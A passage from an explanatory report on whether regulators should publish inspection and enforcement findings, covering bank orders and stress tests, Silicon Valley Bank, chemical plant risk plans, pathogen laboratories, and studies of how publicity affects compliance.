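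Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, used this law as a natural experiment to compare banks that had received secret orders with banks that had received public ones. They could identify the secret orders because regulators had to publish a termination whenever they lifted an old order after August 1989, and the termination gave the bank's name and the date of the original order.

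Kleymenova and Tomy found that regulators issued more orders, and issued them sooner, once the public could see them. The published abstract doesn't give the size of the changes, but earlier drafts do. The first draft, *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019), covers 1,105 banks that received orders between 1985 and 1997 and 920 similar banks that didn't. A bank in a given condition was five times as likely to receive an order after the law as before it.

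Regulators also paid more attention to signs of trouble that outsiders could see in a bank's accounts. Before 1989, a bank with a high capital ratio (at the 75th percentile) was about as likely to receive an order as one with a low ratio (at the 25th). Afterwards it was 0.55 times as likely. This may mean that regulators had become less willing to tolerate obviously weak banks, or that they preferred orders they could easily defend in public and gave less weight to what examiners had learned in private.

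The text of the orders suggests a similar concern with appearances. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works, a 2020 draft found that after the law the average order was 46% longer, harder to read and contained more standard phrases. The orders' length can therefore overstate how much information they give the public.

The fivefold increase is probably an overestimate. Orders typically lasted two to three years, and one issued in 1986 and lifted in 1988 left no public record, so many of the secret orders must be missing from the 2019 sample. The researchers later found some orders from 1983 and 1984 in the National Archives. Their estimates also changed between drafts. In the first draft, a bank with many bad loans was 1.27 times as likely as a bank with few to receive an order before the law, and 1.81 times as likely after it. In the 2020 draft the figures were 1.48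 and 1.75, a much smaller increase.

The savings and loan crisis is another possible explanation, since it would have made regulators stricter anyway. But in the 2020 draft, regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with more newspapers per person, and acted 31% faster there. A national crisis doesn't obviously explain the difference between counties. This is good evidence for the publicity argument as it applies to regulators, because officials who expected people to read about their decisions acted sooner.

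### Deposits left and banks failed sooner

Depositors also reacted to public orders. In the 2019 draft, total deposits at banks with public orders fell by 3.2% to 7% relative to those at banks with secret orders, depending on how the banks were matched. Relative to similar banks without public orders, uninsured deposits fell by about 25% and insured deposits by 15%. Deposits fell more where local newspapers covered the order, though they covered only about one in ten.

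These are serious losses, but most don't look like a run that spreads from bank to bank. In *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, Kleymenova and Tomy found that the money went mainly to other banks in the same and surrounding counties. Deposits returned in the years after the regulator lifted the order.

The banks' capital ratios and loan quality also improved more under public orders than under secret ones, though only modestly. But in the 2020 draft, banks with public orders were 36% to 45% more likely to fail than banks with secret orders, and those that failed did so nearly nine months earlier.

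People who fear runs can argue that publicity brought down banks that might have survived. Another possible explanation is that regulators, who decide when to close an insured bank, simply stopped keeping hopeless ones open. An insolvent bank can go on making bad loans with insured money, so closing it nine months earlier may greatly reduce the insurer's losses. A separate 1991 law also required regulators to act sooner against banks that were short of capital. The sample may exaggerate the difference, because a bank that received a secret order and failed before August 1989 left no termination document for the researchers to find. It is hard to say whether the faster failures were a harm or a benefit of publicity without knowing how many of the failed banks were still solvent when their depositors left.

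The experiment tests only the publication of formal orders. Examination reports stayed secret after 1989, so bankers who spoke frankly to examiners still had some protection. The results therefore can't show whether bankers would become less candid if regulators published the reports as well.

### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left to keep lending. The Fed writes the scenario, including figures for unemployment and house prices, and estimates each bank's losses. In May 2009, during a financial crisis, it published the first such results for 19 large banks by name and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion.

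No run followed the 2009 test. The government had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it from investors, so a bad result came with a credible remedy, and depositors had less reason to fear that others would withdraw their money. The test's success is therefore weak evidence for publishing bad findings about banks without such support.

Investors learned something from the 2009 stress test. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found that investors had largely worked out which banks would need more capital, but not how much. Share prices fell more at banks whose shortfalls were larger than investors had expected. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner later studied tests up to 2015 and found unusually large price movements and heavy trading when the Fed published results. They found no sign that outside analysts had stopped doing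 their own research, which was one of the feared side effects.

In theory, a regulator can have reason to withhold some findings even if investors wouldn't panic. Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner (2018) model banks that can insure each other against losses only while nobody knows exactly which of them are weak. In a simplified version, ten banks need funding. Investors will fund a bank only if they expect its assets to be worth at least $100 million. Four have assets worth $120 million and six have assets worth $80 million, but only the regulator knows which are which.

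| What the regulator publishes | Average value investors see | Banks that get funding |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $96 million for all ten | 0 |
| Every bank's value | $120 million for four, $80 million for six | 4 |
| A "pass" for the four strong banks and four weak ones | $100 million for the eight that pass | 8 |

In this example, partial disclosure is better than full disclosure, which is better than silence. Partial disclosure doesn't deceive investors, because they know the regulator's rule and the average is what they were promised. If five of the ten banks were strong, the overall average would be $100 million and the regulator could stay silent. Under the model, the regulator should therefore disclose more in bad times than in good ones.

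Giving weak banks the same pass as strong ones works only if strong banks can't prove that they are strong, which is one more reason to stop banks from revealing their ratings. It also assumes that funding a weak bank is worthwhile. That is a big assumption for safety, because weak banks that pass would feel no market pressure to fix anything.

Goldstein and Haresh Sapra (2014) agree that publishing stress test results can discipline banks and the regulator, but they also see drawbacks. A regulator that expects the market to watch banks may watch them less carefully itself, and banks may choose assets that look good in the test over assets that are better in the long run.

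That last worry has become more pressing since the Fed proposed publishing the test's workings as well as its results. Large banks had long wanted this, and Hintze (2026) traces the proposal to a 2024 lawsuit in which the plaintiffs complained of opaque models and volatile results. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models and on a rule that would commit it to regular disclosure. The documentation would include the models' equations, variables, coefficients and assumptions, according to a memo the Federal Reserve (2025) released in October. The Fed would publish it every year with the scenarios and invite comments.

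Publishing the Federal Reserve's stress-test models would make it more accountable, because outsiders could check whether its estimates were reasonable. But a bank could also calculate in advance which assets' risks the models underestimate and buy more of them, which would improve its published result while increasing its true risk. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised that year's scenarios and kept banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider public comments on the models. The test applies to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

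### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later the Fed took the unusual step of publishing its own review along with confidential letters and ratings that examiners had given the bank while it was still open.

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate that examiners had issued six findings in late 2021 about how Silicon Valley Bank managed its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money. In May 2022 they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. They lowered its management rating that summer and issued a finding on interest-rate risk in November. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

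Confidential examination had therefore recorded many of the bank's faults, but the bank hadn't fixed them. The case resembles Peach Bottom, where INPO's private warning came more than two years before the NRC shut the reactors down.

Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, is harsher about the findings themselves. The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports a speech of 14 October 2026 in which she counted 54 matters from 2019 to the failure and said that none addressed the bank's core interest-rate and liquidity risks. Supervisors had known of those risks at least nine months before the failure. Her claim is hard to reconcile with Barr's list unless she means that examiners criticised the bank's plans and models instead of telling it to reduce the risk itself. That criticism is fair, and it would mean that the bank might have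 failed even if it had corrected every finding. But this reading of the case also suits Bowman's policy, which is for examiners to issue fewer findings.

Publishing the findings might not have saved the bank. Outsiders could already see much of the underlying problem, and that didn't make the managers fix it in time. The bank had bought long-term bonds whose value fell when interest rates rose, and its accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion in losses that it had not yet had to recognise, almost as much as its $16 billion in equity. Its regulatory filings also showed that about 94% of its deposits were uninsured. Its share price had fallen by more than half since late 2021.

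Depositors began to run only after Silicon Valley Bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after. The bank's own announcement set off the kind of run that defenders of secrecy fear, before examiners had published any findings.

The effect of publishing the findings would have depended heavily on when the Fed did it. In late 2021 interest rates were still very low, and the bank could have sold some of its bonds at a small loss. A published warning about liquidity would probably have caused embarrassment and some withdrawals. By November 2022 nobody had fixed the problem, and the losses on the bonds were so large that the same warning might have started the run four months early.

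The Fed's inspector general could have pressed the Fed in 2022 without alarming depositors, because the inspector general can read confidential findings and publish criticism of the examiners without naming a bank. *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* (Campbell, 2026) describes one such report, in which the inspector general found that staff took several months to update their records after banks had resolved a problem. Counts of open findings, such as the 31 at Silicon Valley Bank, may therefore include problems that the bank had already fixed.

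Pressure on the Fed might still have achieved little if nobody there was clearly responsible for acting. On 18 September, Bowman announced the first results of an independent review of the failure (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) says that the Starling Advisory Group conducted the review and that Bowman blamed the growing number of committees for delaying decisions and obscuring who was accountable. She plans to put one leader in charge of supervision in each of five regions.

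### Wider sharing, but not with the public

In 2026, the FDIC (in June) and the OCC (in August) proposed letting banks share confidential findings without asking permission each time. The OCC's version would allow sharing only with a short list of private recipients, although the ABA Banking Journal (2026) described it as allowing banks to "publicly share" the information. Meyerson and Allexon (2026), in *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues*, list the recipients as affiliates, service providers, candidates for executive jobs, merger partners, trade associations and certain advisers. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) adds that service providers would have to be based in the United States and sign confidentiality agreements. The OCC's plan was still a proposal on 19 October.

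A merger partner who reads the findings can demand a lower price, so the change would create a little market pressure without telling depositors anything. The OCC (2026) also lists among its aims the transparency needed to hold the agency accountable, but most of the six kinds of reader have no reason to check the agency's work. Faster handling of information requests and a proposed 25-year limit on the strictest secrecy would help historians more than they would help people who want a fault fixed. Senator Bill Hagerty has asked the agencies to let banks show findings to members of Congress in confidence. This would come closer to watchdog access, though the bank would choose what to show.

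The agencies are trying to hold less of the most sensitive material. In 2025 the OCC discovered that an intruder had been reading its email, including messages about the financial condition of banks. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* suggests that this breach may explain a joint statement of July 2026. Under that statement, examiners can read items such as network diagrams at the bank or on its systems without taking copies, much as NRC inspectors read INPO's evaluations. A bank can't refuse to show the material, and examiners can still insist on keeping it. But if they keep no copy, an inspector general who later investigates what they knew will have fewer records to review.

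In May 2026 the agencies also proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. The proposal would give more weight to material financial risks and less to criticism of a bank's processes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026). The Fed had already revised its separate rating system for large banks. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reports that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets now count as well managed, up sharply from 2024. The Fed publishes only the total, so outsiders can't check how many of those banks are better run and how many only benefited from an easier test.

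## Chemical plants and high-containment laboratories

While bank regulators worry that disclosure will make depositors panic, the officials who oversee chemical plants and dangerous pathogens worry that it will help someone cause a disaster deliberately. This concern has shaped American disclosure rules for both industries since the late 1990s, and it has also kept much information from the public that would be of little use to an attacker.

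### The plans that chemical plants must file

An American plant that holds more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and update it at least every five years. About 12,000 plants file these plans, including refineries, water treatment plants and cold-storage warehouses. Each plan lists the plant's chemicals, recent accidents, accident-prevention measures and emergency arrangements.

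In four of the plan's nine sections, the company estimates the harm an accident could do outside the plant. It calculates how far a toxic cloud, fire or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. It does so for a worst case, in which the largest container fails in unfavourable weather, and for a more likely accident. The company writes the plan itself, so the plan is not an inspection finding, but neighbours can learn from it how much harm a badly run plant could do.

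EPA first intended to put the plans on the internet. The FBI and others objected that anyone in the world could then sort American plants by the number of people at risk. EPA agreed to leave out the worst-case sections, but campaign groups could still have requested the database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it themselves. Congress prevented this in August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). According to the Congressional Record, supporters in the House presented the act as a balance between local knowledge and national security.

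Two federal assessments followed in 2000. The Department of Justice concluded that gathering scattered public facts helps criminals choose a target. EPA concluded that disclosure would probably make accidents fewer and less severe. The conclusions are compatible, and the two agencies tried to respect both in the rule they then issued, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000). It lets anyone read the worst-case sections but makes them hard to collect.

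### Ten plants a month

People read the sections on paper in federal reading rooms. According to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, visitors may take notes but not photocopy or remove the documents. With photo identification, they can see the sections for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country. They can also see those for every plant whose danger zone reaches the area where they live or work. In 2008 the Department of Justice asked visitors to its rooms to book at least seven days ahead.

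These rules prevent anonymous reading and a ranked national list. At ten plants a month, one person would need more than eight years to get through a thousand. The rules do not keep any one plant's worst case secret, since a visitor can write down the distance and the number of people.

The rooms suit researchers and reporters, who can spare a day for the trip, better than the neighbours they were meant for. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the rules again, acknowledges that even large states have few rooms and that these are generally far from the communities at risk, but it does not give the number of visitors.

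Fire services formally lose less access, because state and local officials can get the plans for their work. Residents can also ask their local emergency planning committee, which federal law requires, about chemicals nearby. But a 2023 survey found 2,554 active committees and 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status, so about a third may not answer.

Better access to the plans would not reveal hazards that the programme does not cover. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had filed a plan for its ammonia, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which the programme did not cover. Firefighters who had read the plan would have prepared for an ammonia release instead of an explosion.

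### A right that nobody has yet used

Since 2017, the government has argued mainly about whether plants must give the less sensitive parts of the plans to people who ask.

| Rule | Who could ask a plant for hazard information | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Anyone | EPA repealed the duty in 2019, before plants had to comply |
| 2024 | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | Plants must comply by 10 May 2027 |
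| 2026 proposal | Nobody, but EPA would publish some data online | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

EPA chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fall within it. The 2024 rule would also make plants disclose which safety recommendations they had declined and why, which is the item most like an inspection finding. The 2026 proposal would drop this requirement. Under the compliance dates in Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, no member of the public has yet been able to use the right in either version. In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*).

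In March 2024 EPA also opened a public website that mapped plants and listed their chemicals, accident histories and emergency arrangements, but left out the worst-case sections. Industry groups asked the new administration to close the site, and EPA took it down late on a Friday in April 2025, as The Lever reported in *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). Lee Zeldin, EPA's administrator, had said a month earlier that the 2024 rule ignored national security experts and made plants more vulnerable to attack. In Grist's *EPA Poised to Roll Back Rule*, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists called the security concerns overblown.

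The removal came too late to keep much secret. Researchers at the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI) had copied the plans in late 2024, and anyone can still search them in EDGI's *Risk Management Plans*. The outdated copy would still be useful to an attacker, because refineries rarely change location, but much less useful to a resident or fire chief who needs to know what a plant stores this year.

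EPA now proposes to bring the site back without the map and to let people search only by county or plant name. This would mostly hinder casual users. Someone who lives near a county line may not think to look up the next county, while a determined attacker can search every county and redraw the map. The proposal also includes an option to close the site for good. EPA concedes that closing it might leave communities and emergency responders without critical information and might violate the law on frequently requested records.

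### How much does publication help an attacker?

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative research group, told EPA that too much transparency helps terrorists and hostile states choose which sites to attack. The argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is. Researchers who searched for deliberate acts against chemical plants found 84. Leaving aside pipelines and transport, they found no terrorist attack on a North American plant since the 1970s. EPA says it knows of no new data linking the release of such information to crime.

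This record is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose, using invented figures, that chemical accidents cost $500 million a year, that publication would prevent 4% of that loss, or $20 million, and that an attack near a city would cost $20 billion. Publication is then worthwhile unless it raises the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 in 1,000. An increase of exactly that size would still leave a 95% chance of no extra attack in fifty years. Full publication has also never had a long trial, because the government has restricted the worst-case sections since 1999 and the search site was open for less than 14 months.

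The benefits of public disclosure are uncertain too. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* notes that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. For nearly all of that time, the public could get information only through the reading rooms and records requests. Chemical plants evidently could improve without much public disclosure, though more disclosure might have sped up the improvement.

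The case for disclosure is strongest for accident histories, because they help neighbours and insurers judge the risk of another accident and are almost useless to an attacker. Of the 801 plants that had a reportable accident between 2004 and 2013, 279 (35%) had another within ten years, while only about 6% of all plants reported an accident between 2014 and 2023.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry could have made up for weak public disclosure with strict private inspection, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. It had a comparable shock in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that set codes of practice for safety, pollution and dealings with neighbours, and required every member to join.

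For more than a decade, though, members assessed their own compliance. The association did not publish the assessments by company, require outside inspectors to check them, or expel firms that fell short. INPO also keeps its reports confidential, but it sends inspectors. Chemical firms also had less reason than nuclear operators to police each other, since a leak at a paint factory would not close the refineries.

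King and Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They weighted emissions from EPA's public Toxics Release Inventory for 1987 to 1996 by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's reputation than to follow its rules.

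That pattern complicates the comparison, because firms that join may differ from the rest in other ways. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data up to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equalled roughly four years of that decline.

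In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating that membership cut their likelihood by about 70%. If both results are right, a likely reason is that accidents harm the firm itself, while pollution mostly harms other people. An explosion wrecks the firm's equipment and injures its staff, so managers have cause to follow a safety code even if nobody checks.

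The pollution results, which people who favour publicity often cite, only partly support their case. Members did worse even though anyone could look up a plant's emissions throughout the period. The public could not see whether a firm kept to the codes, and the association began to require certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s, after the period these studies cover. The accident result matters more for catastrophe, and it suggests that a private code can work without inspectors when the firm bears much of the loss. A toxic release that drifts over a town is a harder case, because most of the loss falls outside the plant.

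### What the 2002 law hides about laboratories

High-containment laboratories study dangerous pathogens in sealed rooms with filtered air. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress responded with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. Under the act, a laboratory that holds any pathogen or toxin on a federal list must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, accept inspections, and report any theft, loss or release.

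The Act forbids the agencies to release several kinds of record under the Freedom of Information Act, including a laboratory's security measures, its reports of thefts, losses and releases, and any registration that identifies it. The agencies may withhold only the parts of an inspection report that identify the laboratory or its pathogens, and only after deciding that disclosure would endanger public health or safety. The ban does not apply to Congress, so its committees can read all of these records in full.

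The Act protects a report that a technician tore a glove more firmly than it protects an inspector's survey of the building, even though the survey would be more useful to a thief. The candour argument explains this better than security does, because the glove report comes from an insider who could have kept quiet.

Laboratories did not always report incidents, even when the reports would be kept from the public. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, in a laboratory there, and the university did not tell the CDC as the law required. The Sunshine Project, a small group that tracked research on biological weapons, uncovered the case in 2007 through Texas's public records law. The CDC suspended the university's work with listed pathogens, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The university could have reported the infection without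 the public finding out, but only to a regulator that might punish it.

### What reporters found in 2014 and 2015

In June 2014 the CDC announced that dozens of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. Within weeks, government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. In 2015 the Army disclosed that its Dugway site in Utah had been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories for about a decade, also believing it was dead.

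In *Hundreds of Bioterror Lab Mishaps Cloaked in Secrecy* (2014), Alison Young of *USA Today* reported more than 1,100 laboratory incidents involving listed pathogens and toxins between 2008 and 2012. Workers needed medical evaluation or treatment in more than half of them. Investigators confirmed five infections, and all five people recovered. The government withheld the laboratories' names, citing the 2002 Act.

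For *Inside America's Secretive Biolabs* (2015), Young and Nick Penzenstadler used state records laws to get incident reports and the minutes of university safety committees, and identified more than 200 high-containment laboratories. Federal regulators had cited more than 100 laboratories for serious failings since 2003. The CDC had referred 79 for possible penalties, and 19 of those had paid fines, but officials would not name them.

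These figures show that regulators were finding faults and sometimes punishing them. But people living near a laboratory with repeated violations, or scientists thinking of working there, could not find out about them. Some of the secrecy also protected the regulator. In 2016 the CDC admitted to the newspaper that its own laboratories had been referred for penalties six times. Disclosing those referrals could embarrass the CDC, but it would not reveal that the agency kept dangerous pathogens in Atlanta, which was already public knowledge.

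### Yearly totals without names

In October 2015 the White House told agencies to be more open about laboratory safety, and in 2016 the two regulators published their first annual report. It gives the number of registered organisations (just under 300) and totals for inspections, losses and releases, and describes the faults inspectors see most often. The regulators have published further reports since.

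Published totals show outsiders whether anyone is inspecting and whether reported incidents are increasing. As with the pilots' reports to NASA, an increase may mean more accidents or more honest reporting. Totals also hide how incidents are distributed. If 250 laboratories report 200 releases in a year, the releases may be spread across most of them, or ten badly run laboratories may account for 150. The right response is better training everywhere in the first case and closing a few laboratories in the second.

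Regulators could publish findings without naming laboratories by giving each one a permanent random number. Readers could then see, for example, that laboratory 147 had the same fault three years running. Because there are so few laboratories, regulators would have to leave out details such as the state and the pathogen, and a local reporter might still identify a laboratory. But the public would know whether any laboratories repeat faults and how long those laboratories take to fix them.

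Since 1 June 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, has required institutions to post the minutes of the committees that review the safety of genetic engineering experiments. *USA Today* previously had to file records requests to get such documents. Institutions may redact some details, but their names are public. Committees may write less in their minutes if they expect outsiders to read them.

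An executive order of 5 May 2025 called for a public source of information on "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. Institutions with federal funding would have to report such projects, subject to limits for national security and trade secrets. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the policy, but the office missed that deadline in September 2025. Both measures concern planned research, and neither changes what the 2002 Act says about inspections and accidents.

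### Which details can be cut out

The facts in these records differ greatly in their use to an attacker. The table is a rough sorting.

| Fact | Use to an attacker | Use to people who want faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, locks and alarms | High | Low |
| A chemical plant's accident history | Very low | High |
| A laboratory's fines and suspensions | Low, except for the name | High |
| Which laboratory holds which pathogen | Moderate | Moderate |
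| How many people a worst-case release would reach | Moderate, mainly for comparing plants | High |

The first two are easy to separate, and agencies do it routinely. Five of the nine sections of a chemical plant's plan contain no worst-case estimates, and the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters notes that anyone can obtain those five sections from the database on request. No one seems to have counted how often redaction works for inspection reports in general. It probably works for most faults in training, maintenance and record-keeping, which take up much of any inspection report and would not help an intruder get in.

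Deciding whether to name a laboratory is harder, because naming one that has been fined confirms that it is registered and therefore holds something on the federal list. Many laboratories have already disclosed this in journal articles, grant announcements and job advertisements, so withholding their names would hide only the fine. But the name of a laboratory that has never mentioned its work may be worth protecting, so a regulator would have to decide case by case.

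Redaction does not work for the worst-case estimate, because a family judging its danger and an attacker choosing a target would use the same number. Officials can only control who reads the estimates and how many each person can read at once. The reading rooms do that, but they make the estimates much harder for neighbours to see. EPA could check where residents live and then show them the estimate for their own address online. A national list would still be laborious to assemble.

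The agency that decides which facts are too dangerous to release is usually one that the facts may embarrass. The CDC regulated laboratories, ran some of them and chose which names to withhold. GAO reported in 2017 that the inspection programme was still not fully separate from the laboratories it oversaw. A congressional committee could have read the unredacted files and asked which deletions related to security.

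## What happened when inspection results were published

Economists have come close to running randomized experiments on publicity in industries where faults are common enough to count. Firms broke the rules less often after publicity in American factories, mines and water systems, and at polluting plants in China. Studies of restaurants and heart surgeons are less encouraging. Nobody has run a randomized experiment on publishing the inspection reports of nuclear plants or laboratories.

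### One factory's press release and its neighbours

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in 29 American states. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces that must follow OSHA's rules (Johnson 2017, *Regulation by Shaming*). In May 2009 OSHA's head office told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and the trade press.

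The cutoff created a natural experiment. A plant with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA issues a press release only for the larger penalty. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so firms had no special reason to bargain for a penalty just below it. Johnson compared later inspection findings at other workplaces near plants on either side of the cutoff. After a press release, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, also reports smaller effects up to 50 kilometres away and fewer workers hurt or killed.

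In the published version, Johnson (2020) calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to have the same effect as one press release. That figure is less certain than the 73%, because the 2017 draft reported the same 73% but converted it into "at least 40" inspections. Johnson also notes in an online appendix that OSHA sees violations only at the workplaces it inspects. If a press release prompts workers elsewhere to complain, OSHA may inspect different sites than it otherwise would have, which could account for some of the change in violations.

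Most of the pressure to improve seems to have come from workers. Workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions, whether or not they were unionised themselves, and did not improve where unions were weak. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) gives the most likely explanation, which is that bad publicity helps workers demand changes and unions help them bargain. Customers can also apply pressure. According to the Duke summary, Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised its violations.

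Any calculation that multiplies the faults one firm records by the share it fixes leaves out the benefit at neighbouring firms. OSHA's press releases covered only the worst cases, yet they changed the behaviour of firms that had never appeared in one. A regulator that publicised its most serious findings and kept routine ones confidential might therefore get much of the deterrent effect while exposing little of what employees tell inspectors.

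### Mine records that were already online

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. The section required mine owners that were registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths at their mines in their quarterly and annual financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, most of these companies also had to tell investors within four business days.

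The federal mine inspectorate had posted its inspection results online since 2000, usually within a day, so anyone could already look them up. But its website ranked 54,506th among American sites by traffic, and an investor who wanted a company's record had to compile it mine by mine.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines of the 151 companies covered by the rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. Citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines relative to the others. The covered coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which added labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue.

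Public anger after the explosion could have made large, well-known companies more careful even without the rule. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at an earlier law, which Congress passed after two accidents killed 14 people in West Virginia in January 2006. That law applied to all mines, and the two groups responded to it similarly. They also checked whether inspectors had started downgrading serious citations to minor ones, which companies did not have to report to investors. Minor citations did not rise, so inspectors had probably not done this.

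A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average after it reported an imminent danger, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment. Investors reacted less when the same kind of citation appeared only on the inspectorate's website. Legal access to a finding is therefore a poor measure of how public it is in practice. The worst-case estimates for American chemical plants, for example, are legally public, but people must book a visit to a federal reading room to see them.

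### Water reports in the post

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to every household. Smaller ones could publish it locally, and very small ones could instead supply it on request.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 drinking-water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail the report reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. For large suppliers, this meant going from about one violation every two years to about one every three. Bennear and Olmstead's later summary, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, put the fall in more serious health violations at 40% to 57%.

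They thought fear of a political response was the most likely cause. Customers can't switch to another water company, and bottled water replaces only a tiny part of what a household uses. The suppliers had already reported every violation to the state, so they learned nothing new about themselves from the reports.

A later national study, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), weakened that explanation. It used federal records from 1990 to 2001 and matched similar suppliers on either side of each size threshold. Disclosure reduced health violations by about a third, and the improvement lasted at least four years. But having to mail the report had no reliable additional effect. Suppliers also responded about equally whatever their customers' income, race or political affiliation, which would be surprising if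 they were afraid of voters. Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that compiling the reports led suppliers to improve their own procedures, though they had no data on those procedures to test this.

If that explanation is right, some of the benefit of publication comes from writing the account, so a plant might also improve if it had to write a plain yearly account of its faults for a watchdog that kept it confidential. The mine study suggests that readership matters, because the mine owners' records were already complete and public before the rule, which mainly changed who saw them. Both results can be true if writing the account improves safety where managers had not been paying attention, and a wider readership improves it where they had.

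Both water studies depend on violations that suppliers and states chose to report. GAO estimated that states correctly reported 76% of health violations to the federal government, but only about 16% of failures to test or report. Earlier research in Massachusetts had also found suppliers timing or choosing their samples to avoid detecting a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because they would have had to read paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers. Recorded violations could therefore have fallen partly because fewer were detected.

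### The same complaint, in public and in private

An experiment in China avoided most of these problems and is the best direct comparison of public and private pressure on firms. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, studied the 24,620 plants whose chimneys and outflow pipes the Chinese government monitors automatically. These plants produce more than three quarters of the country's industrial emissions. The monitors send hourly readings to local environmental regulators, who must also post them online. Regulators therefore already knew about violations, and they often let them pass. In 2019 more than a third of the plants broke an emissions limit at least once.

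The researchers randomly assigned the plants to groups. For about one plant in seven, nobody did anything when it broke a limit. For five in seven, a volunteer complained privately, by direct message to the regulator on social media, through a government website or hotline, or by phoning the firm. For the rest, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator. The private and public complaints followed essentially the same script.

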